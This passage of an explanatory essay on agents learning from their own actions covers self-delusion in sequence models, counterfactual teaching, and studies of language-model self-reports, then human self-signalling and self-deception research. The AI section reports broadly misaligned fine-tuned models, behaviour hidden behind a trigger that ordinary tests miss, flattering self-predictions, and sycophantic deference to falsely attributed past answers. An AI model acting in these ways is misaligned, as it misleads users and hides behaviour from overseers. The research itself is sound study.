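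Ortega and colleagues ran a similar game with five levers. Their expert picks the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best lever gives a reward 75% of the time, and the others 25%. A model that counted its pulls as evidence settled on a wrong lever in two of three runs of twenty pulls. In three more runs, a model that treated its pulls as interventions tried more levers and was mostly pulling the best one by the end each time. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic is the same as before. If a pull counts as evidence, it multiplies the odds that the lever is best by 6, and a failure divides them by only 3.

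### What an action is evidence of

An embedded agent can sometimes learn from its own actions. The office worker who had spent an hour on cat pictures was right to treat that as a reason to suspect the air. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn only from the effects of its actions, which is true in the lever example but not for embedded agents in general.

The difference lies in how the action came about. Let I be all the other information the agent has when it updates. As with the cat pictures, the action multiplies the odds between two hidden states by

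P(a | s₁, I) / P(a | s₂, I)

This ratio is 1 if, given I, the action was equally likely in both states. It can differ from 1 only if the hidden state, or something connected with it, influenced the action in a way that the information in I doesn't already cover. An action can therefore be evidence only about those of its causes that aren't already in the agent's information, and about other things those causes affect.

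The model's pull came from its own prediction, which it knows, and from a random draw that has nothing to do with the levers. The ratio is 1, so the pull is no evidence. The expert's pull came from knowledge that the model lacks, and there the ratio is 9. The model's mistake is to apply the expert's ratio to itself. If it used its own tendencies instead, which are 0.5 for lever 1 in both states, ordinary conditioning would give

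0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2

and the probability of lever 1 would again be 0.2. So the example doesn't show that agents should never condition on what they do. It shows that they need a correct account of how they choose. With such an account, the agents of Meulemans and colleagues can properly treat an action as evidence about similar agents. Ordinary AIXI, which has no beliefs about its own actions, can't delude itself in this way.

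The rule also covers cases where treating an action as an intervention would be a mistake. Suppose the model read in a note which lever was good and pulled that lever, but the note has since dropped out of its memory. The pull is now evidence about the note's contents, and treating it as an intervention would discard that evidence. Similarly, a model working through a long sum should trust its earlier lines, because they contain the results of work it hasn't repeated.

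Ortega and colleagues point out that conditioning and intervening lead to the same prediction if the model can see where the prize is. This is screening off again, as with the man who had noticed his urge to pet the kitten. The two methods nearly agree if the model can observe most of what the expert knew. If someone put the prize into whichever box the model chose, the choice would determine the prize's location even when treated as an intervention, because the choice would now be the cause.

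The brain may make a similar distinction between what it does and what happens to it. It is thought to send a copy of each movement command to the sensory system, so that the body's own movements aren't mistaken for outside events. Ortega and colleagues mention this as a possible reason people can't tickle themselves.

### Training a model to discount its own choices

The model deludes itself because it learned from records in which an informed expert chose every action. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model choose during training while the expert comments:

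1. The model predicts what the expert would do next.
2. It draws its own action from that prediction and carries it out.
3. The expert, who knows the hidden state, reveals what he would have done in the same position.
4. The model's penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the expert's action.
5. The game goes on from the model's action, and the trainer discards the expert's.

They call this counterfactual teaching because the penalty depends on an action that nobody took. For observations, the model learns as usual from what actually happened.

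Suppose the model pulls lever 1 and gets nothing in many training games. Lever 2 is the good one in 80% of these games, so the expert recommends lever 1 in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of them. The model minimizes its penalties by giving lever 1 a probability of 0.26, the same probability it would give if it treated its pull as an intervention. A self-deluded model would give it 0.65. Ortega and colleagues prove that the method has this effect in general if the model is flexible enough to represent the right predictions and training finds them.

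The method requires an expert who knows the hidden state and can follow the model into whatever situations it creates. Recordings of experts aren't a substitute, because if the recorded expert pulled lever 2 and the model pulls lever 1, the recording doesn't show what happens next. The trainer can't switch to a recording that begins with lever 1 either, because a different lever may have been the good one in that recording. More recordings wouldn't help, and Ortega and colleagues left the problem of learning from recordings alone unsolved.

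Language models face this problem because they are first trained on existing text. A conversational model would also have to learn two ways to read each word, one for when it wrote the word and one for when the user did. Ortega and colleagues add that if a model's output ends up in its later training data, that output will only confirm the model's delusions. They don't measure how often any of this happens in real language models, and they expect the effect to be small when the text contains enough information about what its writer knew or wanted.

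### Reporting preferences that nobody described

A language model's output also depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the fast-food AI's answer was evidence about the AI, though not about the menu. Researchers have since tested what language models can report about themselves, and whether they learn it from their behaviour.

In an early study reported in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, or trained them further, on examples of risky choices. The examples never described the choices as risky, yet a fine-tuned model could answer that it was risk-seeking when asked about its attitude to risk.

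Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested more detailed self-knowledge. They made up decisions for 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, which determined how much the character liked or disliked features such as high ceilings. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. The models then made new choices and, in separate conversations, estimated how heavily they weighed each feature.

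The estimates had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights inferred from the models' choices. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relation.) Before fine-tuning, the same models' estimates had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with those weights, so general knowledge about flats doesn't explain the result. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result they cite for people is about 0.80.

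That training also helped the models report preferences that the fine-tuning hadn't given them. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is harder to interpret, because these preferences weren't random. A model might use common knowledge to guess what a character like Jean Valjean would want, and be right because it uses the same knowledge when it chooses for him.

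The models didn't infer their weights from their choices, because no choices appeared in the conversations where they reported the weights. The fine-tuning changed both their choices and their reports. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning on the choices may have made matching reports more likely as a side effect.

Research on the mechanism makes this explanation plausible. According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), models can describe a trained behaviour after a very small change to their weights, and a single steering vector, a fixed push that researchers add to a model's internal activity, reproduces the whole behavioural effect. A push towards risk could make both risky choices and the word "risk-seeking" more likely without the model examining itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large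 Language Models* (2026) instead takes a similar result with a steering vector as a sign that the reports come at least partly from introspection, and the experiments so far fit either reading.

The difference matters less if someone only wants to use the reports as a warning. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. The models rated themselves as more harmful without seeing any examples of their behaviour, and their ratings moved back after further training corrected the behaviour. The effect was strong in models fine-tuned on trivia, but weaker and less consistent in those fine-tuned on code. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this kind of self-awareness weakens when the behaviour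 appears only after a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are also likely to miss behaviour with a hidden trigger.

### Predicting one's own answers

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own responses without giving the responses. As Plunkett and colleagues describe the results, each model predicted itself better than other models predicted it, which suggests that it had some private information. However, as Binder and colleagues acknowledged, a model could do this by working out its response internally and then reporting the feature. The guest at the bed and breakfast similarly found out what he would order by deciding.

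Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they behave in a certain way across many situations, which models can't work out so easily. They used nine behavioural tests and nine models from six laboratories. They ran three of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In one test, a user challenges a model's correct answers in various academic subjects, and the model has to predict how often it will give in on each subject.

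To find out whether the predictions were really about the model itself, Blandfort and Pawar compared them with predictions that involved no self-knowledge:

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's self-report, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's self-prediction, given its record in other parts of the test | 0.19 |
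| An outside model's prediction, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's self-prediction, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction for AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

The second and third rows are the most relevant to learning from one's own actions. A record of its behaviour helps a model predict itself, but it helps an outside model more, so the useful information was in the record and available to any reader. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models were no better at predicting themselves from their own records than from another model's.

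When models predicted from the exact questions, their predictions correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have picked up a general idea of how AI assistants behave from text about such assistants. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. When models had only a description to go on, they gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on tests where a high rate is harmful.

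On the test of general ability, there was little for a model to know about itself in particular, because most models behave alike and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the model. On some tests of whether agents follow a policy, that share was about 97%, yet the models still predicted themselves poorly. This failure has another possible cause, since the models saw only how each task began and had to forecast a long interaction.

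Blandfort and Pawar can't fully rule out that models know more about their bad behaviour than they report. Predictions from the exact questions added a little to what other models' behaviour already showed, with a partial correlation of 0.12. The study also didn't find that the most advanced models described themselves better than smaller ones. The difference was 0.02, with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

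These findings are consistent with the earlier ones. Binder and colleagues asked about single responses, which a model can compute when asked, while Plunkett and colleagues tested unusual preferences they had just trained into the models. How often a model gives in across many questions depends on its overall behavior, and Blandfort and Pawar doubt that any single calculation it makes represents this rate.

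They also tried to give four models self-knowledge by fine-tuning them on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but the training changed how they behaved, so they were partly describing their behaviour before the training. Self-AIXI's self-model has a related problem.

### Changing views after an essay

People who write an essay against their own opinion often shift their opinion towards what they wrote, especially if they feel they chose to write it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested whether GPT-4o does the same. It wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on an unrelated statistical topic. The researchers told it that it was free to choose, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. After each essay, it rated Putin on four questions, with instructions to ignore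 the essay and rely on its broad knowledge.

Its average rating was 1.04 standard deviations above the overall mean after a favourable essay, 1.03 below it after a critical one, and almost exactly at the mean after an unrelated one. These shifts are much larger than experiments on people usually find.

Language models tend to continue a text in the same spirit, so writing praise of Putin may lead a model to rate him favourably whether or not it has anything like an attitude. Lehr and colleagues reasoned that such a context window effect shouldn't depend on choice, and ran a second study with 900 conversations. In half of them they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay, and in the other half they said it could choose but again hinted at which essay they needed. The gap between ratings after favourable and critical essays was 1.76 standard deviations under orders and 2.32 with the apparent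 choice. This difference remained after they adjusted for the quality of the essays, as rated by another model.

Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self, which seems more than the result can support. Telling a model that it may choose also changes the text it reads, and *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* argues that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can affect a model's answers in extreme ways without anything like a self. In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), they maintain that GPT-4o only mimics human dissonance, deny that context explains the results and offer new data.

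If GPT-4o did infer its opinion from its essay, it inferred poorly. The researchers' request largely determined which essay it wrote, even when they said it was free to choose, so the essay was weak evidence of any opinion it already had.

GPT-4o might also have recognised the kind of experiment it was in and behaved as people do in such experiments. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented the task as routine, but when the prompt named the experiment, it did so in 83% of the trials in which the group was wrong. Two Llama models almost never followed the group with either prompt. Bose didn't test essay writing or whether models recognise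 experiments that the prompt doesn't name, so recognition is only a possible explanation of GPT-4o's ratings.

Newer models may also be less easily swayed by what they are told they said before. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to judge moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then repeated each dilemma and falsely told the model that it had previously given a different answer. GPT-4o came to favour the false answer over its original one in 90% of trials. GPT-5.4 did so in 12% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19% and Qwen-3.7-Max in 42%. Much of the effect depended on the word "your" in "your previous answer".

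GPT-4o adopted the same answer in 44% of trials when Wang and Koch presented it as the user's, and in 17% when they presented it as another AI's. This is nearly the opposite of how the model should behave under the rule about evidence. A user or another AI may have considered something the model has not, but the model's own earlier answer was based on the same dilemma and gives it little new information, unless it thought about the question for longer that time.

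## People who act to get good news about themselves

People sometimes choose an act for what they will learn about themselves from it. GPT-4o's opinion of Putin followed the essay it had just written, but nothing suggests that it chose the essay for this reason. Psychologists have put real people in much the same position as the philosopher's imaginary man who leaves the kitten alone so that he can believe he is free of the parasite.

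### An arm in cold water

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), Quattrone and Tversky had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could stand it. The students thought they had joined a study of the psychology and medicine of athletics, according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023).

The researchers then told the students that people are born with one of two types of heart, and that one type brings more illness and an earlier death. A change in tolerance to cold after exercise would supposedly show which type a person had. They told one group that people with healthy hearts can bear the cold for longer after exercise, and told the other group the opposite. Each student pedalled an exercise bike for a minute and then put the arm back in the water.

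Most of the students shifted how long they held out toward the result that meant a healthy heart. Exercise alone can't explain this, because both groups had done the same exercise. The students couldn't change the hearts they were born with, so all they could gain was a better-looking test result.

Exploring Your Mind's *Quattrone and Tversky's Experiment on Self-Deception* (2020), an article on a popular psychology site, reports that 29 of the 38 students denied trying to get a good result, and that 60% of those 29 thought their hearts were healthy. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) says the students who admitted trying were pessimistic about their hearts.

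Their pessimism makes sense, because holding out longer stops being good news once a person notices that she forced herself to do it. Suppose half of all people have the healthy heart, and exercise raises tolerance in 70% of them but in only 30% of the others. A student who finds that she can hold out longer, without trying to, should raise her probability of a healthy heart from 0.5 to 0.7. If she knows she would have held out longer whatever the cold felt like, she learns nothing from her longer time. If she noticed that the pain became unbearable as early as before and she kept her arm in by force of will, her probability should fall to 0.3.

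A placebo effect could also explain part of the result. Most people probably expect to have a healthy heart. A student who expects this, and has just heard that healthy hearts make cold easier to bear, may really feel less pain, as a patient can after taking a sugar pill. He would then hold out longer without cheating. The students who admitted trying show that this can't be the whole explanation, but it could account for some of the 29 who denied it.

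### One vote out of four million

In their second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky asked 315 undergraduates to imagine an election and gave each of them one of two theories about who decides it. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of archived student notes, describes a country with two parties of 4 million supporters each and 4 million independents. Under one theory, supporters of both parties turn out at equal rates and the independents decide the election. Under the other, the independents split evenly and the party that gets more of its supporters to the polls wins.

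A single vote has the same effect under both theories. But under the second, a supporter who votes can take her vote as a sign that people like her are voting too, and that her party will win. Students who read the second theory were more likely to say they would vote. According to Wikisum, they were also more likely to think their decision would affect other supporters.

Believing that is a mistake, but it need not be a mistake to treat the vote as evidence of turnout. Suppose a supporter thinks her party's turnout is equally likely to be 50% or 60%, and sees herself as a typical supporter. If she votes, the probability of the higher turnout rises to 0.545, and if she stays at home it falls to 0.444. Her expected turnout is therefore about one percentage point higher when she votes, or 40,000 votes including her own. Under EDT, all 40,000 count in favour of voting. As with the tickle defence,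 the figure shrinks if she already knows how keen she is to vote.

The student who wrote the notes found the medical experiment much more convincing than this one, because people may not do what they say they would do in an imaginary election.

### Learning what one thinks from what one does

People can get good news about themselves from their own actions only if they treat those actions as evidence. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in the late 1960s and early 1970s that people routinely do this. His self-perception theory holds that people learn their attitudes and emotions partly by observing what they do and in what circumstances. When their inner cues are weak or ambiguous, they are in much the same position as someone watching them. In Bem's example, a man who is asked whether he likes brown bread answers that he must, since he is always eating it.

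Bem meant his theory as an alternative to cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger had proposed in 1957. Festinger thought that people feel uncomfortable when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs, and that they often relieve the discomfort by changing the beliefs. In a 1959 experiment, he and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on very dull tasks and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. On a scale from −5 to 5, the students who got $1 rated their enjoyment of the tasks at 1.35 on average. Those who got $20 rated it at −0.05, and students who weren't asked to lie rated it at −0.45.

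Festinger held that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but that the students who lied for $1 felt uneasy and persuaded themselves that it had hardly been a lie. Bem's explanation doesn't require any unease. A student who sees himself praising a task for $1 concludes that he probably liked it, whereas $20 would explain the praise whether he liked it or not. The $20 has the same effect as the psychologist's payment to the office worker, which meant that her hour of cat pictures was no longer evidence about the air.

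Since both theories fit that result, psychologists looked for cases where they differ. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper reported in 1974 that people who wrote an essay against their own views did not change those views if they had taken a pill they were told would make them tense. They could blame the pill for their discomfort, so they had no need to resolve it. Bem's theory doesn't predict this, because it doesn't involve discomfort.

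Other results favour Bem. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) studied nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some drew to win a certificate they had been promised. A week or two later, these children spent 8.6% of their free play time on the pens, compared with 16.7% for children who had never been told about a certificate. A child who gets a prize for doing something he enjoys has no conflict to resolve, so dissonance does not explain the loss of interest. Bem's theory can explain it, because the child may look back and conclude that he drew for the prize.

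In 1977, Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper suggested that self-perception theory and dissonance theory are each right about different behaviour. People infer their attitudes from their actions when they have acted roughly in line with their views, and they feel dissonance when they have acted clearly against those views.

The evidence has since become weaker. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published an essay-writing study of 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. People who wrote an essay against their own views moved towards the essay's position, compared with people who wrote about something neutral. But it made no significant difference whether the researchers let them choose what to write or told them. Both theories had predicted that choice would matter, because an order removes the responsibility that causes dissonance and also makes the essay poor evidence of what the writer believes.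 Choice did make a difference for GPT-4o. If people do learn about themselves from what they write, they seem to make too little allowance for why they wrote it.

### What an act is worth as news

Bem's theory is about what people conclude after they act. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec, who began publishing on the subject in 1995, asked how the prospect of such a conclusion affects the choice. Their self-signalling model applies to traits that a person cares about, can't observe by introspection, and might reveal through actions. If θ is the person's actual type, the total value of an act x is

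V(x) = u(x, θ) + λ Σ v(t) P(t | x)

where the sum runs over the possible types t. The first term is the ordinary value of the outcome. In the second, v(t) is how good it would feel to discover that one is of type t, and P(t | x) is the probability of that type after seeing oneself do x. Bodner and Prelec call the change in this feeling diagnostic utility, and λ is the weight the person gives it.

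Suppose half of all people are generous and half are selfish. Giving to a beggar costs 2 and is worth 3 to a generous person and 1 to a selfish one, so the outcome alone is worth 1 to a generous person and −1 to a selfish one. Being certain that one is generous is worth 4, being certain that one is selfish is worth 0, and λ is 1.

The answer depends on how people interpret their own acts, and Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe two rules. Under the face-value rule, a person assumes she acted only for the outcome. Only generous people would give for that reason, so anyone who gives becomes certain she is generous. Under the rational rule, she takes into account that people also give to think well of themselves. If only the generous gave, a selfish person could gain 4 − 1 = 3 by giving too, so the selfish also give. Giving is then no evidence of generosity, and the probability of being generous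 stays at 0.5, which is worth 2.

| Type | Giving, for the outcome alone | Giving, taken at face value | Giving, with full self-understanding | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Selfish | −1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Both types give under either rule. If people take their actions at face value, everyone feels confirmed as generous, and half of them are wrong. If people fully understand themselves, nobody learns anything, but the selfish still give because refusing would prove that they are selfish. The selfish would have been better off never meeting the beggar, because they would have kept their 2 units of hope and saved the cost of the gift.

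The result in the last column depends on an assumption about what a person would conclude from refusing. When everyone gives, nobody refuses, so no experience supports the assumption, and conditioning on a refusal means dividing by zero. The assumption is natural, though, because selfish people have more to gain by refusing.

How much a gift reveals about the giver also depends on how much people care about believing they are generous. If being certain of it were worth less than 1 to them, only the generous would give, and a gift would prove that the giver was generous. If it were worth 1.5, half of the selfish would give too, and a gift would raise the probability that the giver was generous only to two thirds.

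Mijović-Prelec and Prelec apply the same reasoning to what people say about themselves. At a party, one of them heard a doctoral student with nothing to show for some six years of work announce that she would finish her dissertation within a year. A friend laughed that she would never finish, and she threw her sherry in his face. Perhaps she had convinced herself by making the claim, reasoning that she would hardly make it if it weren't true. Or perhaps she knew better but had to say it anyway, because "I won't finish" would have been all too believable. In that case the claim only kept the question open without giving her any confidence, which may be why the joke hurt.

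### Guessing the sex of a Korean letter

This theory assumes that one part of a person manipulates what another part believes. Philosophers dispute whether that ever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) minimally describes a self-deceiver as someone who, because of a motive or emotion, seems to acquire and keep a false belief despite contrary evidence. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, argues that self-deception seldom requires an intention to deceive. He cites a study in which 75 women and 86 men read an article linking caffeine to a breast disease. The women who consumed a lot of caffeine were the least convinced. They may just have read the article more critically, or less carefully.

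Mele has said something similar about the cold-water students. In his view, they wanted good news, and this wish led them both to hold out longer and to believe that they weren't doing so on purpose. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that the students produced the evidence as well as misreading it. They argue that whatever made the students hold out longer must have represented both their natural tolerance and the time they were aiming for. This seems too strong, since a student who resists a little more each time he feels like stopping will last longer even if nothing in him represents his natural tolerance.

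They also ran an experiment in which a flattering answer cost money. First, 85 students at Princeton saw 100 Korean characters, which none of them could read, and classified each as more male-like or more female-like. They earned 2 cents for each answer that matched the majority of an earlier group. Then they went through the characters again in a different order, guessing before each one appeared whether it would be male or female, and classifying it once they had seen it. A correct guess also earned 2 cents, but nobody learned any results until the end.

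A student who has guessed "male" and then sees a rather feminine character can admit the error or decide that the character looks male after all. Deciding that it looks male doesn't make the guess more accurate, and it probably costs the student 2 cents. To strengthen the temptation, the researchers promised one group a $40 bonus for the three students with the best guesses. In the other group, the bonus went to the three students who classified best.

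Some students would have changed their minds about characters anyway, but the guesses were blind, so these changes should have contradicted a guess as often as they confirmed it. Among students competing on classification, 18.3% of all trials were changes that confirmed the guess and 11.7% were changes that contradicted it. Among those competing on guesses, the figures were 23.4% and 8.6%. The gap was 6.6 percentage points in the first group and more than twice that, 14.8 points, in the second. Carelessness about the classifications wouldn't explain this, since it should have made both kinds of change more common.

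Students who did this a moderate amount gained the most confidence from it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think these students were unaware of what they were doing, and that students who did it constantly could no longer take their own answers seriously.

### One cigarette

The people described so far want good news about themselves for its own sake. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, 2004) describes people who need it to keep going. A person in the paper's model doesn't know how strong her will is. She later remembers whether she gave in to a temptation, but not exactly how strong it was, so a lapse becomes evidence that she will lapse again.

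A woman who has given up smoking is offered a cigarette at a party. She thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she is strong-willed. Strong-willed people give in at parties with probability 0.1 and weak-willed people with probability 0.5. She will later put the probability that she is strong-willed at 0.23 if she smokes and 0.73 if she refuses. Sticking to her attempt to quit brings 3 units of misery, and 10 units of benefit if she is strong-willed but none otherwise, so she will go on only while she puts the probability that she is strong-willed above 0.3.

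The cigarette is worth 1 unit of pleasure, but smoking it would make her give up. If she refuses it, she will keep trying, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3 by her present estimate. So she should refuse, and a follower of CDT can agree, because what she does now affects her later belief, which affects whether she keeps trying. Smoking this one and still trying would be best, for a total of 4, but she can't count on her later self to do that.

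A lapse hurts her confidence less when she has an excuse. Suppose the party is her sister's wedding, where even strong-willed people give in with probability 0.4 and weak-willed people with probability 0.6. If she smoked a cigarette there, her probability of being strong-willed would be 0.5, and she would carry on. This is why people allow themselves exceptions for holidays and birthdays. But a person who is good at finding excuses may eventually learn nothing about herself from following her rule. Bénabou and Tirole explain the opposite failing in the same way. A miser or a workaholic may be so afraid of what a single lapse would reveal that he keeps to his rule even when breaking it would plainly do him good.

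The evidence for this theory is mostly indirect. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a study in which Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch asked people what they would pay for virtuous goods, such as apples, and tempting ones, such as cookies. People would pay relatively more for the apples when cookies were also on offer, which is when choosing apples shows self-control. In 1975 Peter Herman and Deborah Mack found that dieters ate more ice cream if they had just drunk a milkshake, whereas other people ate less. The dieters may have decided that they had no willpower, but they may equally have thought that they had already broken their diet for the day and could start again tomorrow.

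Another well-known finding about self-control did not replicate. Ariely and Wertenbroch reported in 2002 that people who set their own deadlines did better work than people with only a final one. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) repeated their second study with adult participants and did not get the original results. Deadlines are a separate topic from self-inference, but how well self-imposed deadlines work matters to Bénabou and Tirole's theory, which is meant to explain why people can bind themselves by rules they set themselves.

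### Roller coasters and polling stations

A large field experiment by Ayelet Gneezy and three colleagues, published in 2010, fits the self-signalling model well. More than 113,000 riders of a roller coaster at a theme park could buy a photograph of themselves. When they could pay whatever they wanted, 8.4% bought one, paying an average of $0.92. When they could still pay whatever they wanted but half of the money went to charity, only 4.5% bought one, paying an average of $5.33.

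Paying 50 cents for a photograph is a bargain when the park keeps the money, but it looks mean when half goes to charity, and many customers apparently preferred to go without. They may have worried more about the cashier's opinion of them than about their own. However, Gneezy and other colleagues later found that diners at a restaurant in Vienna paid more when nobody could see what they paid.

Results from another line of field research have been harder to replicate. In 2011 Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported that people were more likely to vote after answering survey questions about being "a voter" than after answering the same questions about "voting". The first wording was meant to make voting a way of proving what kind of person one is. Among 88 Californians in 2008, turnout was 95.5% with the "voter" wording and 81.8% with the "voting" wording. Among 214 people in New Jersey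 a year later, it was 89.9% and 79.0%. Alan Gerber and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in 2016 and found almost no difference. Bryan's group replied that the new experiment had used dull primary elections, in which people would take no pride in being a voter. In 2019 they reanalysed data from a further replication and claimed that it did show the effect. Even if they are right, changing one word is unlikely to raise turnout by anything close to 11 or 14 percentage points.

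The cold-water experiment had fewer than 20 students in each group, and it seems no one has directly replicated it. FORRT's *Reversals & Replications*, a catalogue of repeated studies in social science, reports that effects that do replicate are on average half as large as first reported.

The closest thing to a replication is an experiment in *Effort denial in self-deception*. Women changed how much pain they tolerated when doing so would be a good sign for their future skin, but their ratings of their own effort moved in the opposite direction. The paper proposes that people are unsure how much of an act was their free choice and how much was due to factors outside their control, and that they attribute it to whichever suits them. The ratings could also be accurate, because expecting good skin may have made the pain easier to bear, so that the women held out longer with less effort.

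*Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) makes a similar point in terms of interventions. A person who has intervened in his own behaviour to get a better result may treat that result as something he merely observed. In four experiments, people tracked a dot on a screen after hearing that their speed was a sign of their intelligence. They adjusted their speed in the flattering direction only when the feedback on it was vague. Exact figures made it harder to pretend that they had only observed their own performance.

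### When it makes sense

Under CDT, it can be rational for people to act to feel better about themselves, as long as the feeling outweighs any harm the action does. Causal theorists would call the cold-water students' behaviour a mistake, because staying in the water hurt and did nothing for their hearts. But a student could answer that it also brought relief, which counts under CDT because his action caused it. In the self-signalling model, the good news is pleasant in itself, whereas in the parasite problem only the parasite and the kitten had any value. Reassurance can still do serious harm. If the heart condition had been real and treatable, a student who had reassured himself might have skipped the doctor.

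EDT doesn't clearly support these students either. Once a student knows that he is holding out to get a good result, staying in the water longer stops being good news, so he has no evidential reason to do it. His behaviour looks sensible only while he misunderstands why he is holding out. A defender of EDT can therefore say that the experiment shows people reasoning badly about evidence rather than following EDT.

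*A Response to Prelec* discusses a Calvinist tempted to sin and a former smoker tempted by a cigarette. For each of them, giving in even once would be bad news. On the usual reading of Calvinism, God has already decided whom to save, and a life without sin is a sign of being chosen but not a means to it. Refraining therefore gives the Calvinist only peace of mind, and not even that if he suspects he refrained just to get it. The smoker has a better reason to refrain, because what she believes about herself will affect whether she smokes next week.

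The voters are harder to judge. *Causality and Self-Signaling in Economic Games* suggests that some apparently irrational choices in games with other players become rational once the players count the value of the signals they send themselves. That would justify a vote that makes the voter feel like a good citizen. But CDT and EDT would still disagree, as they do in Newcomb's problem, about whether she should also count the 40,000 other votes that hers makes more likely.
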